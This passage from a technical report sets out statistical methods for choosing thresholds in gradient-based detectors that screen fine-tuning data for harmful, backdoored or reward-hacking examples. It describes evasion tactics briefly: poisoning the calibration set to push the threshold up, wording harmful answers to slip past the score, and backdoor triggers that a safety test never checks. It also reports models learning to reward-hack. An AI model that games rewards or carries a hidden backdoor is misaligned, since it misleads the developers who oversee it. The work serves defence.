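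| | Other formats | Reference's format |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold (0.113): false-positive rate | about 0% | 5% |
| One threshold (0.113): true-positive rate | 0.4% | 91% |
| Separate thresholds (0.047 and 0.127): false-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Separate thresholds (0.047 and 0.127): true-positive rate | 75% | 75% |

Both policies flag 1% of all benign updates. But the single threshold misses nearly every harmful update in a format other than the reference data's, and all of its false alarms come from one kind of data.

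Grouping by answer length is also worthwhile. The gradient of a long answer averages over more tokens, so more of the noise probably cancels and the common component makes up a larger share of the gradient. Scores for short answers should be more scattered.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) calls calibration within groups Mondrian conformal prediction. This method multiplies the clean data needed, because each group requires its own calibration set. With small groups, a developer can instead subtract each group's mean score, divide by its standard deviation and set one threshold on the rescaled scores. Estimating a mean and a standard deviation takes far fewer examples than estimating the cutoff for the top 1%. This shortcut assumes that the groups' score distributions have the same shape. The means and standard deviations should come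 from clean data outside the calibration set.

### Conformal p-values

The same calibration scores can also show how unusual a new update is. The conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of clean scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 clean scores are at or above the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Flagging updates whose p-value is at most α is the same as using the kth-highest clean score as the threshold. The p-value's scale doesn't depend on the model, the group or the kind of score, so a developer can compare updates from different groups.

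Its validity rests on one assumption, exchangeability. The n calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable if every order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely when the new update is benign. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. The new score is then equally likely to be the highest, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest. If there are no ties, p is its rank divided by n + 1, so

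chance that p ≤ α = k / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 clean scores and α at 1%, the chance of a false alarm is 10/1,001, just under 1%. Ties can only raise p, which makes a false alarm less likely. The 1 in the numerator counts the new score itself. Without it, a benign update that scored above the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero, even though benign updates score that high once in every n + 1 draws on average.

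The proof does not require normally distributed scores or a good detector. If the alignment score were pure noise, the false-positive rate would still be 1%, but the true-positive rate would also be only 1%.

Exchangeability is easy to break by accident. If the calibration examples helped to build the centred reference, they will score lower than new benign examples, and the threshold will be too low. If the model has already trained on them, their gradients may also differ from those of new examples. Removing a few "obviously odd" examples from the calibration set but not from the data being screened also makes the threshold too low. The safest approach is to draw the calibration set at random from the same stream as the data being screened, and only then check that it is clean.

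The chance that an update with a p-value of 0.01 is harmful also depends on the base rate of harmful updates and on how often they score that high, so the p-value alone doesn't imply a 99% chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure in section 7 uses all the p-values together to limit the expected share of flags that are mistakes.

### How many clean updates are enough

The 1% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this average doesn't guarantee a 1% rate for the one set the developer has. A set that happens to lack high scores gives too low a threshold, which raises the false-positive rate for every update checked against it. The paper uses an earlier result that the false-positive rate for a particular calibration set follows a beta distribution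 with parameters k and n + 1 − k if scores are continuous and independent.

For 1,000 clean scores and a target of 1%, the parameters are 10 and 991. The average rate is 1.0%, but the middle 95% of draws range from about 0.5% to 1.7%. The relative uncertainty depends almost entirely on k, the rank of the score that serves as the threshold:

| k | Clean updates for a 1% target | For 0.1% | For 0.02% | Realised rate in 95% of draws, as a multiple of the target |
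|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.03 to 3.7 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 |

The 0.02% rate is the cap derived from reviewers' capacity in section 4. At that rate, reaching even the second row takes 50,000 clean updates. A 1% target requires at least 99 clean updates, because the smallest possible p-value with n clean updates is 1/(n + 1).

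Calibration on this scale takes little compute compared with the screening itself. Kim and colleagues needed about one hour on a single graphics processor to compute 2,240 gradients for a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, 10,000 calibration scores would take four or five hours, and screening a million examples would take about 450. The answers in their examples were mostly a word or a letter, so both calibration and screening would take longer with longer training examples.

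The table assumes independent scores. If 1,000 clean examples come from 50 templates, or from 50 long conversations cut into pieces, they carry less information than 1,000 separate ones, and the realised rate can be further from the target.

A developer who needs to be confident in the threshold from a single calibration set can choose a stricter one. With 1,000 clean scores, setting the threshold at the tenth highest gives an actual false-positive rate above 1% in about 46% of calibration sets. Setting it at the fifth highest reduces that to about 3%. The algorithm of Tong, Feng and Li (section 4) achieves its guarantee this way. The stricter threshold lowers the average false-positive rate to 0.5%, but it also lowers the true-positive rate from 22% to about 15% for a detector with a d′ of 1.56.

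That adjustment covers a single target rate fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that they are valid at every target rate at once for at least, for example, 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 clean scores, this raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. A developer who wants to act only on p-values below 0.001 would therefore need a larger calibration set.

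A related calculation can check a threshold that someone else has set. Suppose the developer scores n fresh clean updates and none exceeds the threshold. If the true false-positive rate is x, this happens with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which equals 5% when x is about 3/n. So with 95% confidence, the rate is below about 3/n. If none of 300 clean updates is flagged, the rate is probably below 1%. Supporting a claim that it is below 0.02% requires 15,000 clean updates with no flags. A published false-positive rate of "0%" on 100 benign examples is compatible with a true rate of 3%.

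### Ranges on many directions

Some detectors compare each item with hundreds of directions. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) look for behaviours added to a model by fine-tuning, such as hidden backdoors. They subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and find the 20 main directions of change in each of two weight matrices per layer. As the fine-tuned model processes a conversation, they measure the cosine between its activations and each direction. Their detector screens conversations rather than training updates, but its way of setting thresholds would also work for gradient scores.

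The rule is to record the lowest and highest cosine on each direction over a set of clean conversations, then flag a new conversation that falls outside any of these ranges. Suppose there are n − 1 clean conversations. By exchangeability, a new clean one has a 1/n chance of being the highest on a given direction and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. Adding up these chances over t directions gives

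false-positive rate ≤ 2t/n

A gradient detector that treats only high scores as suspect would need only one end of each range, which halves the bound to t/n.

The bound can be far above the actual false-positive rate. Zhong and Raghunathan monitor all but the last three layers, which makes 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model. They set the ranges using nine-tenths of their 50,000 conversations, which gives a bound of about 5%. Keeping separate ranges for the user's words and the model's roughly doubles that. On the remaining conversations, the measured rates for backdoored models were only 0.2% to 0.7%. The bound is higher partly because it counts a conversation once for each range it leaves, and partly because Zhong and Raghunathan ignore any excess below 0.01.

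A detector with several reference directions, such as Reddy and colleagues' cluster centroids, can avoid the bound if the developer calibrates the threshold on each update's highest score across all the directions. The target rate then holds however many directions there are and however much they overlap. Some directions may have higher benign scores than others, so it helps to rescale each direction's scores first, using separate clean data.

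The false-positive rate also depended on the kind of clean text. For four models with backdoors added by reinforcement learning, it averaged 0.7% on conversations from the same mixture as the calibration set, 0.3% on exam questions, and 1.0% on prompts from another collection of real chats. The 1.0% figure comes from only 1,000 prompts per model, so its difference from 0.7% could be partly chance, but the exam questions clearly produced fewer flags. A developer who tested only on exam questions would underestimate the false-positive rate on real chats.

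As with GradSafe in section 3, an easy set of clean data can make a detector look better than it is. Zhong and Raghunathan retested BEAT, a backdoor detector whose false positives had originally been measured on 100 short prompts. At a 2% false-positive rate on the larger mixture, which includes jailbreak attempts, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of backdoor uses, depending on the model. Zhong and Raghunathan's own method caught at least 98.7% at a lower false-positive rate.

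### Calibrating on harmful examples instead

A developer can also calibrate on known harmful examples, which fixes the true-positive rate. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this to protect a model with mostly public weights from harmful fine-tuning. The method adds a fixed layer after the model's last block. This layer scores each training example using activations rather than gradients, by comparing the model's activations on that example with those on 100 harmful examples. The score is a ratio that is close to zero when the activations are similar. If the ratio is at or below a threshold, the layer stops the example's gradient from reaching the rest of the model.

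To block a share b of harmful examples, they sort the harmful reference examples by ratio, from low to high, and set the threshold at the ratio that covers that share. Their main tests set b to 100%, so the threshold is the highest ratio in the harmful set. They then measure how many safe examples pass.

| Source of harmful examples | Safe examples passed, Qwen | Safe examples passed, Llama |
|---|---|---|
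| JailbreakBench | 100% | 100% |
| HarmfulBench | 100% | 100% |
| BeaverTails, unsafe part | 79% | 69% |

This procedure doesn't limit the false-positive rate. The rate was zero in four cases, but 21% and 31% in the other two, where harmful and safe examples are harder to tell apart. It would be higher with a weak score. For a detector with a d′ of 1.56, the threshold that catches 95% of harmful updates also flags 53% of benign ones.

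The true-positive rate is also less certain than the 100% target suggests. Attack success stayed at its original level after harmful fine-tuning in all six cases because the layer blocked every harmful example. But those examples came from the defender's own reference set, and for JailbreakBench and HarmfulBench, the same 100 examples were used to build the layer and to attack the model. New harmful examples would probably have higher ratios, because building the layer pushes the ratio towards zero for the examples used.

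For BeaverTails, Huang and colleagues set aside another 100 harmful examples that were not used to build the layer and used them in calibration. A new harmful example from the same source should escape about 1 time in 101 on average, by the same argument as for clean data. Harmful examples of a different kind can escape far more often. In a further test with some unfamiliar harmful examples, the ones that escaped sometimes changed the model enough to disable the protection.

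Setting the threshold to flag every example in the harmful set is also risky if some are mislabeled. One benign example in a harmful set of 200 could determine the threshold and cause the detector to block a large share of safe data. A threshold that flags 95% of the harmful set is less sensitive to such errors.

Calibrating on harmful examples makes most sense when a miss is far worse than a false alarm and the likely attack is well known. Even then, scoring a clean set is useful for measuring how often the threshold raises false alarms.

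### Harmful examples hidden in the clean set

Large sets of "clean" data often contain a few harmful examples. These tend to have high scores, so they take up places at the top of the sorted list and raise the threshold. The false-positive rate then falls below its target, and the detector misses more harmful updates.

The damage depends on how the share of hidden harmful examples compares with the target rate. Suppose a calibration set of 1,000 examples contains some harmful ones, which all score higher than the benign ones, and the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If ten are harmful, the threshold is the lowest harmful score, and a new harmful update exceeds it with probability 10/11, or 91%. If 20 are harmful, the threshold is in the middle of the harmful scores, and the probability falls to 10/21, or 48%, even though the detector separates harmful from benign examples perfectly.

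*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured this effect on six image datasets, where the task was spotting images from a different source. It also tested two ways of cleaning the calibration set. The first removes as many of the highest-scoring items as there are hidden outliers. The second has a person label the 50 highest-scoring items and removes only the confirmed outliers. The target false-positive rate was 1%. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's averages, compare detection with what a perfectly clean calibration set would give.

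| Hidden outliers | False positives, no cleaning | After removing top scores | After labelling top 50 | Relative detection, no cleaning | Relative detection, top 50 labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 86% | 100% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 65% | 98% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 51% | 91% |

The equal-variance model predicts a similar pattern for a gradient detector with a d′ of 1.56, although these are not gradient scores. If 5% of the calibration set were harmful, the detector's false-positive rate would fall from 1% to about 0.4% and its true-positive rate from 22% to 13%.

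Removing the top scores without checking them fails because some belong to benign items. The threshold is then too low for new benign items that score just as high. Labelling the top scores avoids this because the benign ones can be put back. Using the same 50 labels on a random sample wouldn't work at this target, since a calibration set of 50 can't produce a p-value below 1/51, or about 2%.

Reviewers labelling data for gradient detectors tend to approve harmful examples that look harmless (section 4). These examples stay in the reference set and keep the threshold too high. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of removing high-scoring refusals because they mention crimes, which lowers the threshold and causes the detector to flag more refusals.

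Hidden harmful examples that score low do much less damage. At worst, they all score below the threshold, so the top 1% of the reference set is entirely benign. If 5% of the set is harmful, this raises the false-positive rate only from 1% to about 1.05%. The main risk of contamination is therefore that the detector misses more harmful updates.

Rules that base the threshold on the single highest clean score are the most fragile, because one harmful example in the clean data can set it. Zhong and Raghunathan suspected a problem of this kind with one backdoored model, whose triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", words that were frequent in the clean conversations. The detector flagged only 27% of triggered prompts before the model began to answer and 67% after it finished. When they trained a similar model with rarer trigger words, the rates rose to 53% and 70%. The common words may explain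 much of the shortfall before the answer, but they explain little of the shortfall after it.

An attacker who can add data to both the calibration set and the training set can exploit the same weakness. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, adding ten very high-scoring examples to 1,000 clean ones raises the threshold above every benign score, and adding more can raise it above most harmful scores too. The attacker doesn't need to know the reference direction exactly, since openly harmful text of the right kind will usually score high. Drawing the calibration set from sources that outsiders can't write to prevents this, but that data may differ from the data under test, which may make the false-positive rate miss its target. A practical compromise is to calibrate on the trusted source, score a sample from the open one too, and have someone inspect the highest scores wherever the two distributions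 differ.

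## Setting a threshold without labelled or clean data

Calibration needs benign updates that resemble the ones under test. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers often has none, because every customer sends a different, unlabelled dataset. Hu and colleagues consider it impractical to label part of each dataset, and a threshold chosen on one may not suit the next. The company has to derive the threshold from the scores, from the behaviour of models trained on the filtered data, or from a guess at how much to remove. Each option relies on an assumption, usually unstated, about the base rate of harmful updates.

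### One bell curve or two

GradShield gives an example a high score if training on it would make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. To guess a threshold, Hu and colleagues fit the dataset's scores with a single normal distribution and with a mixture of two normal distributions that each have their own mean, standard deviation and share of the data. The mixture always fits at least as well, so they choose it only if its log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability density it gives the observed scores) is higher by more than a set margin. If they choose the mixture, they assign each example to one of its two distributions and set the threshold at the highest score in the lower one. Otherwise, they set it at the mean plus two standard deviations.

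The mixture estimates the base rate from the data, but only if both groups are large enough and far enough apart to show up separately in the scores. It assigns an example to the upper group if the example's probability of belonging there is above one half. This is the decision rule from section 4 with misses and false alarms treated as equally bad.

Fitting a two-part mixture also assumes that one part is the harmful examples and the other is the benign ones. In the illustration in section 5, 20% of benign examples shared the reference's format and scored four standard deviations above the rest. A mixture would fit those scores very well, and a threshold between its two parts would delete a fifth of a clean dataset. Most of Hu and colleagues' tests combine one ordinary task with one kind of harmful example, so their scores probably form two groups more clearly than scores from a real customer's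 data would.

The fallback rule flags about 23 of every 1,000 examples even when the dataset is wholly benign and its scores are normally distributed, because about 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations above its mean. Harmful examples raise both the mean and the standard deviation, so the threshold rises as they become more common. The table shows this effect under the equal-variance model with a d′ of 1.56.

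| Harmful share | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Share of data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | – | 2.3% |
| 1% | 2.1% | 32% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 21% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 4% | 2.0% |

The two-standard-deviation rule removes 2–3% of the data whatever the base rate, so it suits only datasets where a few per cent of examples are harmful. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 20% of any set of scores can lie two or more standard deviations above the mean, so a single pass cannot remove all the harmful examples if they make up more than a fifth of the data.

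### How GradShield tests and adjusts its guess

Hu and colleagues don't rely on the guess alone. Their full procedure is:

1. Fine-tune the original model on the whole dataset and test its safety. If it passes, release it and filter nothing.
2. If it fails, score every example with the original model and guess a threshold.
3. Remove the examples above the threshold, fine-tune the original model on the rest and test it again.
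4. If it is still unsafe, refit the distributions to the remaining scores and lower the threshold. If it is safe but does poorly on the customer's task, raise the threshold.
5. Stop when the model passes both tests. After a set number of failed attempts, reject the customer's request.

Step 4 is a binary search, in which each failure rules out the thresholds on one side. It assumes that removing more data makes the model safer, which was not always true in the Tulu 3 sweep in section 4.

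The safety test in step 1 protects benign customers from the fallback rule. A model trained on a wholly benign dataset will usually pass, so the provider doesn't compute a threshold or remove 2.3% of the data. If ordinary data erodes safety, as He and colleagues found it can, the model fails the test and the provider filters the data.

The test is also sometimes wrong, though. The original Llama model complied with 4% of the test's 100 harmful questions. If a provider tolerates up to 5%, a model with a true rate of 4% will fail by chance about one time in five. A more serious problem is that if the test doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, the model would pass step 1 and GradShield would not score any examples. For this reason, Hu and colleagues exclude backdoors and harmful data hidden in ciphers from their claims.

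The main experiments mixed 100 harmful examples into 1,000 ordinary ones, mostly dialogue summaries, and tried only one guessed threshold. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation filter are content classifiers.

| Harmful data | No filter | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers to harmful requests | 98% | 75% | 7% | 1% |
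| Red-teaming conversations | 16% | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| Harmless-looking "identity shift" examples | 75% | 29% | 53% | 1% |

The advantage over content filters is largest in the last row, where the text shows little sign of harm. GradShield was not the best defence in every case. Mixing 100 safe examples into the data cut attack success to 0% for the red-teaming conversations, but left it at 93% for the direct answers. The score treats "I" as the start of a refusal, so Hu and colleagues tried to evade it by beginning every harmful answer with "I can help with this." Attack success after filtering was still only 7%.

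They then fixed the dataset at 1,000 examples and varied the harmful share.

| Harmful share | No filter | After one search | After two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | not run |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | not run |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

The first guess works when harmful examples are a minority but has almost no effect when they make up 90% of the data. This may be because the mixture then splits the harmful examples into two groups and removes only the higher-scoring one. Refitting the mixture to the remaining scores corrects much of the problem. A provider would presumably not accept the last result, 25%, and would search again or reject the request.

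The score on the customer's task stayed between 0.50 and 0.54, even when only 100 of the 1,000 examples were summaries. The model evidently needs few examples to learn this task, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much over-filtering would lower the score on a harder one.

Scoring the dataset takes about as long as one epoch (one pass through the data), which Hu and colleagues count as a 25% overhead on a four-epoch job. Retraining adds more: a dataset that fails the first test needs four epochs of training, one of scoring and four of retraining, which makes nine epochs instead of four. Each further search adds another four. For a benign dataset, the only extra step is the safety test.

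The original model must also be safe. Hu and colleagues scored one mixed dataset with a series of checkpoints and trained a new model on the examples kept by each checkpoint's scores. The new models stayed safe when the checkpoints had been trained only on benign data. But if the checkpoints had also been trained on harmful data, their scores no longer separated harmful from benign examples, and the new models became harmful. This may be because a compromised model already assigns high probability to harmful answers, which gives them small gradients. The model fine-tuned in step 1 may be compromised in this way, so the scoring in step 2 has to use the original weights. For the same reason, GradShield can't repair a model that an earlier customer's data has damaged.

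This is the reverse of the insecure-code result in section 3, where the gradient score worked only after the model had become misaligned. The two scores measure different things, and a developer can't assume either checkpoint is right without testing it.

### Looking for a gap in the scores

*RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fits mixtures to gradient scores for robot training data. To score a human demonstration, it takes the cosine between the gradient at each moment and the gradients from clean demonstrations of similar situations, then averages over the demonstration. Since the reference is good behaviour, demonstrations with low scores are suspect.

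The method uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters, to choose between one normal distribution and two. With 100 scores, BIC favours a mixture with separate standard deviations only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 6.9. If BIC favours one distribution, the method keeps every demonstration, so a clean dataset with normally distributed scores usually loses nothing. If BIC favours two, the method removes each demonstration that has more than an 80% chance of belonging to the lower distribution. By the cost rule, this cutoff treats losing a good demonstration as four times as bad as keeping a bad one. That may be sensible for scarce robot data, but it is too lenient for screening dangerous examples.

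The rule was tested on four real tasks, where about 20% of the demonstrations came from unskilled operators. The robot made 80 attempts after each kind of filtering.

| Data removed | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Fixed 10% | 50.0% |
| Fixed 20% | 63.75% |
| Fixed 30% | 61.25% |
| Automatic | 67.5% |

The automatic rule beat the fixed 20% cut by only three attempts out of 80, which could easily be chance. But it did at least as well as the best fixed share without being given the base rate. This was easy because the scores' AUC averaged 0.98. The method still needs a small set of clean demonstrations to build the reference, although not to set the threshold.

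A threshold can also go between two clusters of scores, where scores are rarest. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoor examples by measuring how evenly a gradient spreads over many directions, rather than where it points. It fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores and sets the threshold at the lowest point between the two peaks. If there is no second peak, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. This approach requires strong separation between the groups. Two equally large normal groups with the same standard deviation form two peaks only if d′ is above 2, so the scores of a detector with a d′ of 1.56 would have only one.

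GradSentry flagged every example poisoned with a backdoor that adds a malicious link to the model's answers, at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate, fell to 50% or less for two clustering-based methods when more than half the data was poisoned, while GradSentry's averaged 98.8%. GradSentry raised more false alarms when less of the data was poisoned. On one set of questions, with 10% of the data poisoned, 42% to 46% of its flags were wrong.

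An automatic threshold can fail even when the scores separate poisoned from clean data well. Zhao and colleagues normally take gradients from the model's last layer. When they used a middle layer instead, the best possible threshold gave an F1 of 95%, but the automatic one gave 18%, the same as flagging everything when 10% of the data is poisoned. A histogram of the scores with the threshold marked on it would reveal this kind of failure.

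### Clustering gradients and inspecting a few examples

GRIFT, the reward-hacking detector from section 2, needs no reference direction in advance. Wang and colleagues compute the gradient for each answer, compress it to 1,024 numbers and scale it to length 1 to get a "fingerprint". The K-means algorithm then divides the answers into two clusters by placing two centres so that the total squared distance from the fingerprints to their nearest centre is as small as possible. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, reads the 16 answers closest to each centre. GRIFT labels the cluster with more honest answers among its 16 as honest and the other as reward hacking.

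This turns out to be a gradient-direction detector too. If h is the centre of the hacking cluster and o the centre of the honest one, a fingerprint f is closer to h when

f · (h − o) > (|h|² − |o|²) / 2

The reference direction is therefore h − o, and the threshold lies halfway between the centres. Under the equal-variance model, a halfway threshold is best when β is 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β is 1 when half the answers are hacks.

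Wang and colleagues compared GRIFT with two other detectors. TRACE cuts a model's reasoning short and checks how early it can already give the rewarded answer. CoT-Monitor asks a language model to read the reasoning and judge it. These are approximate F1 scores against labels from the hint-swap test, or from GPT-5 for the logic task:

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | CoT-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 80% | 60% | 40% |
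| Code | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Maths, early in training | 77% | at most 53% | at most 43% |

The table's F1 scores are weaker evidence than they look, because F1 depends heavily on the base rate and on which class counts as the target. At the fifth training step, Wang and colleagues list 226 hacks and 32 honest answers for logic, and 109 hacks and 261 honest answers for maths. If these counts match the test data, calling every logic answer a hack would give an F1 of 93% with hacks as the target, above GRIFT's 83% at that step. Calling every maths answer honest would give 83% with honest answers as the target, above GRIFT's 77%.

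Using GRIFT to choose training data gives better evidence. Of the correct maths answers GRIFT selected as honest, 88% passed the hint-swap test, compared with 71% of those TRACE selected. Models trained on GRIFT's selection then solved 37.1% of test problems honestly, compared with 35.0% for TRACE's selection and 32.0% for a random one.

GRIFT fails when one kind of answer becomes rare. On maths, its F1 fell from 0.77 at step 5 to 0.76 at step 10, 0.67 at step 15 and 0.16 at step 20, by which point about 92% of answers were hacks. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to clustering's tendency to form groups of similar size.

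To see where this preference comes from, suppose that honest and hacked answers differ by three standard deviations in one direction, and that fingerprints also vary by one standard deviation in an unrelated direction. Separating the true groups reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centre by π(1 − π) × 9, where π is the share of hacks. This is 2.25 when π is 50%, 0.66 at 92% and 0.43 at 95%. Cutting the answers in half along the unrelated direction reduces it by 0.64 whatever the share of hacks. When that share is above about 92%, K-means can therefore reduce the distance more by splitting the answers on something unrelated to hacking.

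Wang and colleagues consider late detection less important because by then the model has largely collapsed into hacking. But the formula is symmetrical, so the same failure should occur when hacks make up less than about 8% of answers, which is when a developer would most like to catch them. If there are no hacks, K-means still makes two clusters and GRIFT still labels one of them as hacking, so it could discard around half of an honest dataset. A simple safeguard is to act only if most of the inspected answers in the suspect cluster are hacks.

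Inspection is better at identifying the more honest cluster than at estimating its share of honest answers. For code, the expert model judged 94–100% of the inspected answers in that cluster to be honest, but by the hint-swap test only 55–59% of the cluster's answers were honest, compared with 9–10% in the other cluster. Some of the overestimate may arise because the inspected answers are near the cluster's centre and so unusually typical of it, and some because the expert model is too lenient. Inspecting a random sample from each cluster would remove the first cause.

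Clustering also depends on an assumed number of clusters. On the logic task, a third group of answers had appeared by step 25, and F1 had fallen from 0.83 to 0.77. Using more clusters from the start may not solve this, since on the maths task at step 10 it lowered K-means' F1 from 0.75 to 0.72 with three clusters and 0.63 with four.

### Removing a fixed share

The simplest policy is to remove the highest-scoring 10% or 20% of examples and make no attempt to find a natural threshold. If the harmful share is π and the developer removes a share f, then even with a perfect ranking

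precision ≤ π/f and true-positive rate ≤ f/π

Choosing a fixed share of the data to remove means guessing how much of it is harmful, unless benign data is so plentiful that losing some hardly matters. If the share is 20% and only 1% of the data is harmful, at least 95% of the removed examples are benign. If half the data is harmful, the same share leaves at least 60% of the harmful examples in place.

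*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reduces the harm from a badly chosen threshold by using it only as a first stage. It ranks examples for a text-summarising model by the absolute size of their influence, keeps the top 20% as suspects and passes them to a second filter that examines their meaning. False alarms in the first stage then lead only to some extra checking, but poisoned examples outside the top 20% never reach the second filter.

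Sometimes removing a fixed share of examples is the only workable choice. In the career-advice experiment from section 2, WildGuard classified the bad advice as unsafe, so its labels did not distinguish between examples. Paulo and colleagues instead ranked the examples by WildGuard's underlying probabilities and removed a fixed share.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested how much the share of examples kept matters. Their method filters on gradient length, not direction, and their data contains no deliberately harmful examples. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. In each batch, they first dropped examples whose loss was more than one standard deviation from the mean, which removed about 32%. They then kept the remaining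 examples with gradient lengths closest to the median, up to a fixed share of the original batch.

| Share of batch kept | Attack success rate | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 59.3% |
| 20% | 6.0% | 58.1% |
| 40% | 5.5% | 57.1% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 57.2% |
| Random selection | 11.8% | 55.0% |
| Everything | 16.6% | 54.2% |

The result depends little on the share. The differences between the first four rows are small compared with the variation across seeds and training stages, which has a standard deviation of 5.4 points in the 20% row. When the share is 60%, the loss filter has already reduced the batch to 68%, so the gradient filter removes only about 8 more examples in every 100, yet attack success is still far lower than with all the data. Much of the benefit may come from the loss filter, and a run with that filter alone would show how much.

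A separate experiment gives clearer support for filtering by gradient length. A larger Qwen model trained on the 20% of an instruction dataset with the longest gradients had an attack success rate of 18.4%, compared with 12.7% for a random 20% and 5.8% for the 20% closest to the median length. The examples with long gradients were mostly short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, while those with moderate gradients averaged 54.6. The filter therefore removes examples more for their format than their topic, and a customer who wants one-word labels could lose the most useful examples. Bach and colleagues list the fixed share as a limitation and suggest adjusting it to the safety loss observed during training. Their method makes training take about 1.5 times as long.

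### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | Training runs | If harmful examples are rare | If they are the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradShield | A reliable safety test and an uncompromised model | One, plus one per search | Removes nothing if the first model passes; otherwise may remove benign data | First guess removes too little; further searches help |
| Mixture chosen by BIC | A small clean reference set | A one-epoch warm-up and one full run | May see one group and keep everything | May mistake groups within the harmful data for harmful and benign |
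| Valley between peaks | Strongly separated scores | One | Relies on a fixed threshold if there is no second peak | Worked at 90% on planted backdoors |
| GRIFT | 32 inspected answers | One, after scoring | Splits the honest answers and discards many | Splits the hacks and keeps many |
| Fixed share | A guess at the base rate | One per share tried | Most removals are benign | Most harmful examples remain |

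A developer can label a small random sample to find out which of the last two columns applies. If none of 100 examples is harmful, the base rate is probably below 3%, and a two-cluster split or a 20% cut would remove mostly benign data. If 50 are harmful, one pass of GradShield is unlikely to be enough. The sample will underestimate the base rate if the harm isn't visible in the text, so a short training run followed by a safety test is a useful second check.

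None of these methods suits the smallest base rates in section 4, such as 250 poisoned documents in a million. A group that small hardly changes a fitted mixture or moves a cluster centre, and a safety test without the trigger won't reveal the poisoning.

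## Controlling false discoveries when screening a whole dataset

Capping the false-positive rate does not limit the share of flags that are wrong, because that share also depends on the base rate of harmful examples (section 4). Suppose a detector with a d′ of 1.56 screens 10,000 training examples at a false-positive rate of 1% and catches 22% of the harmful ones.

| Harmful examples | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
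|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,100 | 50 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 220 | 90 | 29% |
| 100 | 22 | 99 | 82% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff for p-values by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 10,000 examples to at most 10%, it flags only examples with p-values of 0.00001 or less. This is usually too strict for a large dataset, where a few false alarms among many correct flags would do little harm. *On the Benjamini-Hochberg Method* (Ferreira and Zwinderman, 2006) describes Bonferroni and uncorrected testing as two extremes and presents the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure as a balance between them.

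### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published this procedure in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, which counts as zero when there are no flags. Given p-values for m updates and a target q, the developer:

1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest;
2. compares the kth smallest with the limit kq/m, for every k;
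3. finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below its limit;
4. flags the k updates with the smallest p-values.

Here is the procedure for ten updates with q at 0.1.

| k | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.06 | No |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.07 | No |
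| 8 | 0.41 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | No |

The procedure flags five updates. Bonferroni applies the first limit, 0.01, to all of them and flags three, while an uncorrected cutoff of 0.1 flags six. The procedure flags every update up to the last "yes", so if the fourth p-value were 0.045 and the fifth 0.048, it would still flag all five, even though the fourth would exceed its own limit.

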